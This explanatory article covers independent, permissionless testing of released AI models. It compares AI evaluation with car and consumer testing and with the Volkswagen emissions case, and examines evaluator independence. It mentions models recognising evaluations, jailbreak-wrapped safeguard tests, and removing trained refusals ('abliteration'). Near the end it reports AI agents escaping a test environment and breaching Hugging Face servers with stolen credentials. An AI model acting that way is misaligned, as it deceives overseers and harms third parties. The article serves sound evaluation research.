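# Independent testing of publicly released AI models without developer permission

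## What it means to test a released model without permission

Testing a released AI model without permission means evaluating it through access open to any customer or downloader, without an agreement with its developer about the test. That access may be an app, a website, a paid programming interface (API) or, in some cases, a file that anyone can download. The tester chooses the questions, pays the ordinary price and decides what to publish. The tester may still tell the developer about the test, and the ordinary terms of service still apply.

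Several kinds of organisation work this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute regularly evaluates publicly available models, in addition to the tests it runs with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). Consumer Reports, the American group that buys the cars it rates from ordinary dealers, now opens accounts with financial apps to test the AI inside them. Hand wrote in *Test AI, Against What?* that nobody at the companies knows which accounts are the group's. Journalists at NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and found that chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Academics at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and, Fortune (2025) reported, collected more than 16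 million answers. Benchmark groups write fixed sets of tasks that others can run on each new model. For example, ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

The two main questions about the practice are how much independence it gives testers and what they cannot find out, however well they work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding definition of independence. Evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. An evaluator who is free to publish may still rely on access that someone else can withdraw. The US telecommunications agency NTIA acknowledged in *Facilitate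 Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that outsiders can do some evaluations without the developer's collaboration, but said that others need documentation, data, code and models.

### What it is often confused with

Developers test their own models and choose which scores to publish. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The company published no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack a model while it works as an agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested all three areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written and kept private.

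In cooperative testing, the developer agrees to give the tester access, often before release and usually with conditions on confidentiality and publication. This access can include things that no customer can buy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of the model saved at various points in training, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, unedited reasoning traces, and the ability to switch safety filters off. The developer also sets the timetable. For example, Apollo Research, a safety testing company, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

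A single report can combine testing that needs no permission with testing that relies on developers' help. CAISI needed no permission to download GLM-5.2, which anyone could do. But it compared the model's capabilities with those of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 running with their outer safeguards disabled. The public versions do not offer that configuration, so CAISI could hardly have made the comparison without the developers' help. The centre's remit covers both kinds of work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which carries the centre's present name, lists voluntary agreements with developers as well as assessments of American and adversary systems.

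*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. The scale runs from self-review, to a second team in the same reporting line, to an outside firm that the audited organisation pays, to a third party such as a regulator. Someone who simply buys access to a model takes no fee from the developer, which is an advantage over the paid firm, but lacks the regulator's legal power to inspect records that no product exposes. The buyer also lacks the access described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), where outsiders examine a developer's internal systems almost as freely as its own staff can.

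Malicious probing is harder for a provider to distinguish from testing. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Safeguard tests use much the same kinds of requests. CAISI wrote and sent 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then sent them again inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. From an unknown account, that traffic could easily pass for an attack. A test differs from an attack in the sender's purpose and in what the sender does with the answers. CAISI scored the answers it received for compliance and detail and published the rates.

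### The thing under test

A model consists of weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Developers save many versions along the way, called checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly in the weeks before its launch, so the checkpoint that outsiders examine before release may differ from the one the public gets. A model is open-weight if the developer lets anyone download the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them on its own servers.

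Customers usually reach a model through a product, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. A company may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), web search, a memory of earlier conversations and filters to the model, so two products that run the same model can give different answers.

Safeguards also come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other protective behaviour trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are what the provider places around the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers, or checks on accounts. Testers need to know which layers were present before they can interpret a refusal or the lack of one. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop working software exploits, the model never refused. This result applies only to the model-level safeguards, because CAISI added no system-level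 ones, and someone running the model at home might not add any either. Such a person could also remove the trained refusals, a procedure practitioners call abliteration, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Four routes to a model

| Route | What the tester controls | What the tester sees | How it may differ from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
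| Consumer app or website | The words typed, the account, the apparent location | Answers and cited sources | It is the product, though each user's history can change it |
| Developer's paid API (a connection for software) | Prompts, usually the system prompt, and settings such as temperature (how random the answers are) | Answers, with data such as length and response time | It may lack the app's instructions and filters |
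| Third-party host | Much the same as the API, often with many models through one connection | Much the same as the API | The host may run a compressed copy or allow shorter inputs |
| Downloaded weights | All settings, the hardware, further training | Outputs and the model's internal workings | None of the developer's outer safeguards; errors in the tester's own set-up |

The app and the API give testers black-box access, which means they send inputs and read outputs. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with white-box access, which lets testers examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Outsiders without an agreement get white-box access only when the developer has released the model's weights.

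The app comes closest to what the public experiences, but it is awkward to study because that experience varies between users. For States United's *AI and Elections*, testers used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. The API is far easier to automate and removes the effect of any one user's history, but it also leaves out parts of the product that a study of what voters read on their phones may need.

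*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, warns that different third-party hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One reason is quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money.

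Testers who download a model's weights don't have to rely on a host, but they have to run the model correctly themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a version at 8-bit precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users, and used the settings that Z.ai recommended. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. CAISI still cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own API might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards.

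Not every route is open for every model, and the routes may open on different days. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### One test from start to finish

A study from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how such work usually goes. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked whether chatbots give voters accurate and complete answers about how to vote. They chose ten states, mostly ones with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, after consulting current and former election officials, and five leading questions containing false or disputed claims. They put every question in both English and Spanish,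 which made 400 prompts for each of six models, or 2,400 in all.

The team accessed five of the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one API. Meta offered nothing comparable, so analysts opened new accounts, used software that made them appear to be in the right state, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, resetting its memory each time. They could not be sure that the reset cleared everything, and the team warns in its report against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

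The researchers then used each company's free default model, left the temperature at the provider's setting, turned web search on and started every question with no earlier conversation. These choices suit a question about typical use. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to work at elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. Even the answer format can affect scores. On mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a particular format that Z.ai had supplied. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers who adjust prompts in this way to do it on one set of questions and report results from another. It calls failure to do so one of the most common and most consequential mistakes.

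Then the tester runs the questions, preferably several times each, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, even at a temperature of zero. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and say that small differences between models are only indicative. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, so by a rough calculation a score near 64 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Four of the models scored between 61 and 66 percent, so their order means little. GPT-5.5, at 89 percent, was clearly better than those four.

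Scoring needs a standard set before anyone reads the responses. The ISD team had compiled full correct answers from official sources. A language model compared each response with these answers and flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then classified the responses as accurate, incomplete, outdated or wrong. Across all the models, 71 percent of the English responses were accurate and complete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55 percent were accurate and complete. For the leading questions, a language model did the scoring alone, and analysts checked a 5 percent sample.

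A company's reply can reveal a weakness in a study's method, or at least a dispute about it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, covered another midterm study, in which researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three. Anthropic replied that part of the research had used an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit responded that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

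Other people should be able to repeat a published test, so the publication should include the model version, the provider, the exact prompts, the settings and the full record of answers. De la Fuente and colleagues printed their prompts in both languages and offer the answers and scores to researchers on request. They had collected all the answers by mid-June 2026, and noted that the companies might change how their products handled election questions before voting began.

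## How car and consumer testers obtain what they test

Consumer testers have long needed fair samples of products whose makers want good results, and the two best-known testers get them differently. Consumer Reports buys everything it rates from ordinary sellers. Euro NCAP (the European New Car Assessment Programme), which gives cars safety star ratings, buys some cars anonymously and picks others from early production, and manufacturers often pay for the tests. Comparing AI testing to car testing can therefore mean different things, depending on which tester is meant.

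### Consumer Reports buys at retail

Consumer Reports has worked in much the same way since 1936. Staff shoppers, or anonymous "secret shoppers", buy products at full price in the same places as everyone else. According to its *Research & Testing* page, the group accepts no samples or advertising and gets most of its money from members and donors. Its shoppers buy products that vary by region, such as house paint and food, in several parts of the country.

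A product supplied for testing may differ from the one an ordinary customer gets, because the company could choose a good unit or check it first. The seller might also behave differently. Hand, a senior director at Consumer Reports, tells of a car dealer who learned after the sale that the group had bought one of his cars. The dealer told its test-track staff that he would have treated the customer differently had he known.

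Hand puts the cost of buying products, sending out shoppers and refusing samples and advertising at more than $30 million a year. Consumer Reports gives a similar figure on its own page for testing, rating and reviewing more than 10,000 products and services, so the purchases are probably only part of the cost. It also offers subscriptions to its data, including to manufacturers, so it has some commercial dealings with the firms it rates, but those firms don't supply or choose the samples.

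Testers also can't learn everything from a purchased sample. They learn little about how often a washing machine model breaks down after five years by testing one in a laboratory. Consumer Reports fills this gap by surveying its members about products they own, and it invites about 3 million of them to respond in a typical year.

### The same method for financial AI

In 2026 the group extended its method to AI in banking, lending and insurance. Its testers download an app, open an account, deposit money and transfer small amounts. They read the messages they get when something goes wrong.

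Testers had to decide what a good product would do before they could rate anything. Hand compares this with car seats, which engineers can't rate until they have defined what a seat must do in a crash at 35 miles per hour. Hand writes that without criteria, testers would come back with anecdotes. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles, each with criteria, indicators and test procedures. Consumer Reports drew on its earlier tests of payment apps, banking apps, crypto exchanges and investment platforms, and consulted academics, regulators, nonprofits and financial firms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the work.

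Banks already check their models, but mainly to protect themselves. They check whether a model is accurate and well documented, and whether its errors could cost the bank money. In *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, an article introducing the framework, Consumer Reports points out that a model could pass all those checks and still be designed to extract money from customers. According to Hand, the model risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative AI.

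One of the nine principles, the "duty of vigor", shows what a customer's view can add. Hand imagines a woman whose bank's app turns down her car loan application, citing her credit profile. The app doesn't tell her that the law entitles her to a more specific reason, or that she can dispute wrong information. Every word in the message may be true, so a tester would notice the omission only by reading it as a customer and knowing what it should contain. Hand invites banks to run the same procedure before launch.

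A tester with an ordinary account cannot check the whole standard. Consumer Reports' *Principle 5*, on reliability, includes criteria that any patient customer could test, such as whether the product answers similar questions consistently and calculates compound interest correctly. But it also requires a log of all changes to models and code, with the names of the developers involved, which only the company can provide. *Principle 8*, on discrimination, calls for tests with invented customers who have the same finances but differ in protected characteristics, followed by statistical tests for differences in treatment. An outsider could do this with a chatbot by changing a few details in the prompt, but could not as easily apply for a real loan in an invented name. The principle also calls for tamper-resistant records of each financial decision, which the company holds.

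### Euro NCAP buys some cars and selects others

Euro NCAP depends more on the companies whose products it tests. Each of its member organisations sponsors at least one assessment a year, typically of a model that is important in its own market, and manufacturers often ask for ratings of their own cars, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* page. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a model's sponsor to pay for the tests, the assessment and the publication of the result. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory too, but Euro NCAP makes the final decision, and no make may be tested at the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

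Euro NCAP follows the same test procedure whether or not the manufacturer pays. When a member nominates a car, the rules don't give the manufacturer a veto, but it can tell Euro NCAP that a newer version is coming soon and ask for a test of that version instead. If waiting would push the result into a later publication year, the manufacturer has to take over the sponsorship.

Euro NCAP can't test every combination of engine, body and equipment, so it tests one variant of each model. To choose it, Euro NCAP needs the manufacturer to list every variant and state which safety equipment is standard on all of them. It then takes the best-selling variant with only the standard safety equipment. Equipment that buyers can have removed or that needs a paid subscription does not count as standard. These rules leave the manufacturer little room to choose a flattering version.

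If a car is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys up to four from dealers, anonymously, according to its *The Car Selection Explained*. Once the cars reach the laboratory, Euro NCAP gives the manufacturer their vehicle identification numbers (VINs) and asks it to confirm the specification. If dealers don't have the car yet, Euro NCAP may randomly choose cars at the factory or VINs from a list that the manufacturer provides. It accepts cars directly from manufacturers because buyers need ratings early in a model's life, and manufacturers want them at launch.

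When Euro NCAP buys anonymously from a dealer, the manufacturer doesn't know which cars it will take. If Euro NCAP instead picks at random from a list, the manufacturer knows that Euro NCAP will test one of the listed cars and could in principle prepare them all. The protocol therefore penalizes manufacturers if inspectors find a part that does not belong on a production car, such as one with a "prototype" label. Euro NCAP repeats the test at the manufacturer's expense and withholds the rating until the new result is in. For that manufacturer's next two models, it takes cars by a method other than a VIN list, such as from dealer stock, at least a month after customers start to receive them. If the manufacturer refuses to pay for the repeat, Euro NCAP may pay for it and publish what the inspectors found.

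Euro NCAP test cars must run the latest software version, and the laboratory compares the version on the car's screen with the one the manufacturer declared. Euro NCAP publishes that version number with the result, so owners can compare it with the one in their own car.

Euro NCAP needs technical files or predicted results from the manufacturer for some parts of its assessment. If a member is sponsoring the car and the manufacturer withholds this material, the car gets no score for those parts. If the manufacturer is the sponsor, testing can't begin and Euro NCAP publishes no rating. A manufacturer could in theory keep a weak car unrated this way, but only until a member takes over the sponsorship, which a member may do six months after the first cars are registered. From then on, the car loses points for missing data.

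AI testers could copy some of these practices without anyone's permission, such as recording the version they tested or giving no credit for safety claims that a developer won't document. It is less certain that a developer would care about a poor result. Around 90 percent of new cars sold in Europe have a valid Euro NCAP rating, so a carmaker has reason to worry about a poor one.

Other parts, especially selecting cars before they go on sale, depend on a working relationship with the manufacturer. Euro NCAP still requires the test cars to have the same production status as the cars on sale when the rating is published. Outsiders who test an AI model before release may have no assurance that it matches the version the public will get.

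Manufacturers can also ask for a retest after an unexpected problem. They must find the cause, correct it in production, arrange to update the cars already built and pay for the work. The new result replaces the old one, which Euro NCAP does not publish. Drivers get a safer car but can't learn from the rating how the original performed. A tester who bought the car and had no obligations to the manufacturer could publish both results.

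### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. The first public evidence came from a project in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in everyday driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) valued the contract at about $69,000.

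For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, two from rental agencies and one from a private owner. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and did not name the manufacturers. All three were certified to meet the same federal limit on nitrogen oxides, about 0.04 grams per kilometre. The team checked the cars for faults and found none. They then fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it on five Californian routes covering a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. They also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

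Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the five routes, and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The engineers also ran A and B through the standard test cycle on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and B 0.016, both well within the limit. On its long trip, Vehicle B met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed, so a short drive on such a road could have missed the problem.

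WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, their software recognised the official test because regulators had published exactly how the car would speed up and slow down during it. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. US rules at the time did not require on-road checks of ordinary passenger cars with portable equipment, so the official programme had no routine way to detect the difference.

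The road tests showed the gap but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they had tested. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) established that Volkswagen was cheating, after running their own tests and asking the company increasingly detailed questions. The Justice Department found that Volkswagen answered for more than 18 months with data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical problems. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted to the software in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars.

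So the engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission, but they did have help from a regulator, whose laboratory provided the comparison. Regulators could also demand answers from Volkswagen, which a university could not. The EPA changed the official tests too, announcing a week after its first formal notice to Volkswagen that it would start screening cars for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

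### Which premises hold for AI models

The case for buying a product and testing it assumes that the tester possesses the product, the sample matches what other people buy, the product stays the same after the sale, and it can't detect a test. These assumptions don't always hold for cars. They may or may not hold for AI, depending on whether the tester has downloaded the model's weights or is using a hosted model, which runs on someone else's servers.

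| Premise | Car | Downloaded weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester possesses the product | Yes | Yes, a full copy | No |
| The sample matches what others buy | Usually, if the maker has not prepared it | Yes for other downloaders of the same file, not always for people who use an app | Only partly, since the service can vary between users |
| The product stays the same after the sale | Not if the maker can update its software | Yes | No |
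| The product can't detect a test | Not always | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, and the provider may notice too |

Testers who have the product itself control how they test it. The West Virginia engineers could fill a car with instruments and drive it up a mountain, and Euro NCAP can crash the cars it buys. Someone with a model's weights can also repeat a test on the same file years later, because testing doesn't use up the copy. A customer of a hosted model buys only the answers, while the provider keeps the model and can retire it or close the customer's account. People outside the company may then be unable to repeat the test.

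Downloaded weights are also a more representative sample than a single car, because correct copies of the same file are identical, while cars of the same variant can differ slightly. A tester therefore has the same weights as anyone else who downloaded that file, though people using the model through an app may get something different.

Using an ordinary account to test a hosted model is partly like buying a product anonymously, since the developer hasn't picked out a special version for the tester. But one account may not be representative, because the service can vary between users. Consumer Reports buys house paint in several places, and AI testers could partly address this problem in a similar way, by running the same questions through several accounts and subscription plans.

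Software updates can now change how a car performs after it leaves the factory. In May 2018 Consumer Reports found that its Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, far worse than any other current car it had tested, and declined to recommend it (*Tesla Model 3 braking*, 2018). About a week later Tesla sent out a software update. Consumer Reports retested the car, which now stopped in 133 feet, and recommended it. Jake Fisher, its director of auto testing, had tested more than 1,000 cars and had never seen one improve its track performance in this way.

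Updates can also make a product worse. In 2014 Volkswagen issued an update that helped cars it had already sold recognise emissions tests by tracking the angle of the steering wheel. It told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. An AI developer can publish a new version of a model's weights, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The provider of a hosted model can change it at any time, sometimes without telling customers.

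The hardest of the four problems is that a product may detect that it is being tested. Hand writes that a car can't tell when it is on a test track, whereas language models can be quite good at recognising an evaluation. The contrast is less sharp than this, because Volkswagen's cars recognised laboratory tests using only software that matched their movements against a published pattern.

Volkswagen had put the software in the cars it sold to the public, so a car bought anonymously from any dealer would also have passed the laboratory test. The engineers caught it because they ran a test that the software did not recognise. Buying anonymously stops a manufacturer from preparing the sample, but it can't stop the product from behaving differently in a test. Similarly, someone who downloads a model's weights can hide the test from the developer, but the model may still recognise it from the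 wording of the questions. With a hosted model, the provider can also see the requests.

A product can do well on a familiar test without detecting that it is being tested, because its maker designed it for that test. Car makers know Euro NCAP's protocols in advance. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that, according to its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, when a company earns stars for particular tests, "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars". For years those tests used fixed speeds and set-ups. Euro NCAP has begun to define a range of conditions for crash-avoidance technologies and to test wherever it likes within that range.

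AI testers can similarly keep their questions private, as CAISI did with its software-engineering benchmark, or make them look like ordinary use. But other people can't easily repeat a secret test. Consumer Reports publishes its procedures for financial AI so that laboratories, banks and regulators can run them. Testers could follow Euro NCAP's approach as a compromise, publishing the kinds of question and the scoring rules but writing new questions each time.

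## Which kinds of independence it gives

Someone who buys access to a model doesn't need the developer's approval to test it, but may still depend on the developer for the service or for help with the cost. Independence is therefore easier to judge as several separate freedoms: to choose what, how and when to test; to interpret and publish the results; to get funding from someone other than the developer; and to repeat the test later.

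### Control over the test and over what it runs on

Adan and colleagues turn their definition of independent evaluation into a framework called PAAI, after its four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power has two parts. An evaluator with design authority decides what to test, which harms count and how to score the answers. An evaluator with infrastructure authority controls the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. Access means the terms on which other people supply those things, such as who may apply and when a grant runs out. Adequacy is whether a test is rigorous enough and suits the people and places its results will describe. Independence is whether evaluators can choose targets and publish without approval, keep testing as new models come out, and probe a model hard without risking their access to it.

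Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. One was Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages, which the research community Masakhane designed and used to test OpenAI and Anthropic models through their commercial APIs. OpenAI gave the project free credits and employed several of its co-authors. Masakhane controlled the design and published independently, but the providers could have ended its access, so Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial. They rated only two projects as highly independent. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition on processors that a foundation grant had paid for, and a group of South African universities studied the sentiment of tweets on its own hardware and paid cloud services.

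A group can contribute to a test without controlling it. In a 2025 exercise by the international network of government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. The published records don't show that Kenya had any right to run its tasks again, and Adan and colleagues rated Kenya's independence as minimal.

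They have few cases, so they present these ratings only as a pattern. They acknowledge that the pattern partly results from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The ratings still help show how independent an ordinary customer can be. Someone who pays full price for a hosted model chooses the questions and decides what to publish but relies on a service that the provider can withdraw, which matches their description of partial independence. Someone who downloads the weights and has enough computing power could reach the high level.

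Another measure of independence is AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first version dates from late 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the forum's launch event, describes it as a network of independent evaluation organisations. Adan and colleagues summarise the standard as requiring at least open-ended query access to the model, enough computing power and time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and also applies its rules on conflicts of interest, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

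A careful customer can meet much of this standard without the developer's permission. A paid API allows open-ended questions, and the tester decides how long to spend and what to write. But query access is only the minimum. SecureBio also asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Customers of a closed model can't usually buy such a version. A tester must also document the test, for example by recording the settings and disclosing who paid. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions for the African participants, and they expect few academic evaluations anywhere would.

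### Choosing the target, the method and the timing

A customer can test any model on sale and compare competitors directly. De la Fuente and colleagues put the same voting questions to six companies' models without having to negotiate with each company. In cooperative testing, the developer decides who gets access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests and how people interpret the results. However, customers can test only released models, so their results come after the company has decided to release the model.

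The comparison is less one-sided on method. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gathered details of outside testing from company surveys and published documents. Google DeepMind let its outside evaluators choose their own methods and gave them a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. OpenAI and xAI had gone further and shared versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A customer can choose a method without anyone's agreement, but only from those a public interface allows. A tester working with the developer may therefore have less control over the test but still be able to learn more from it.

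Cooperative testers often have to work quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before a release was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks, and xAI more than five. A tester who is an ordinary customer can start on the day of release and continue for as long as the model is on sale. Researchers studying an election can run their questions every day until the vote, as the MIT team did.

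Both kinds of tester can lose the chance to repeat their work. A cooperative tester may have examined an early version that the developer never released, under an agreement that has since ended. Customers can rerun a test on a hosted model only until the provider changes or retires it.

### Who may publish the results

Testers who cooperate with developers usually have to negotiate what they can publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers tend to grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 index describes some of these terms, though companies may have changed them since.

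| Company | Terms for outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May publish after the company has reviewed the text and possibly redacted it |
| OpenAI | May publish independent tests of a released model without approval; need approval to publish tests done before release under a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Give their data and analyses to the company, whose own experts rate the severity of any harm and write the reports |
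| xAI | May publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | May publish without approval once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No terms listed |

Google DeepMind's arrangement shows why it helps to separate the kinds of independence. Its evaluators could choose how to test the model, but the company interpreted their findings and paid them for their time.

OpenAI's distinction matters most to organisations that do both kinds of testing. An ordinary customer has signed no confidentiality agreement and needs no approval, though the terms of service still apply. An evaluator that has worked with OpenAI before a release can also run independent tests on the released model and publish the results. In principle, it could test the public version for a weakness it had found in confidence, and report the weakness if it was still there. Whether such a test would count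 as independent would presumably depend on the contract.

An organisation that does both kinds of work also has to keep track of what it learned in confidence, whereas a journalist with a paid account has no such information to protect. METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI agents can do and whether people could lose control of them, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. This policy, described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), covers its non-public access to models and its relationships with the companies.

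A company's right to review a report doesn't always give it a veto over the findings. SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove results for being unfavourable. It also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Under the terms OpenAI described, METR published its full report on GPT-5, but OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's findings to include in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

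### Whether the need for access softens findings

The main argument for buying access like anyone else is that the tester has no special access to lose and so can be blunt. Evaluators who rely on a developer's cooperation will want it again for the next model, which could lead them to soften their findings or leave some out.

There is good evidence that cooperative testers depend on the companies. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It writes that this reliance affected the project's design, including the decision to offer participating companies a "silent exit option". Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation as a whole relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

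Developers can also depend on evaluators. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already proved comparably safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A company that must admit an evaluator can still prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. The EU has yet to settle some details. In its *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the European Commission asked experts which independence requirements external evaluators should meet.

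It is harder to show that dependence softens what evaluators write, because readers never see what an evaluator leaves out. The most forceful accusation comes from the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose author writes that insiders at evaluation organisations say they can't publicly criticise AI companies without losing API access. The insiders are anonymous, and the author gives no example of a suppressed finding. The author also advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, and suggests that donors fund it instead of evaluators. Still, a critical reply beneath the essay called the fear of losing access a much better criticism than the essay's other complaints about evaluators' ties to the industry.

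According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. The post describes the tests as informal pilots that should not be called audits. By 2026 METR was publishing much more. It sent companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor changes in response.

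METR wrote that the published report lacked several interesting details that had supported its main claims. It didn't think they mattered enough to its conclusions to require a specific warning to readers, but it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. Readers therefore saw less of the supporting evidence than METR had, though this doesn't show that a company changed a conclusion.

Evaluators also have a reason to be frank, because their reports are of little use if readers don't trust them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments may provide independent methods and greater confidence in companies' safety claims. A developer that wants that confidence has some reason to choose an evaluator known for criticism. The pressures could balance differently for a small evaluator with one major partner than for a well-funded one that works with five.

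### The dismissals at OpenAI

Cooperative testing also depends on what a developer's employees feel able to tell outsiders. This became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In July, OpenAI disclosed a security incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

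On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

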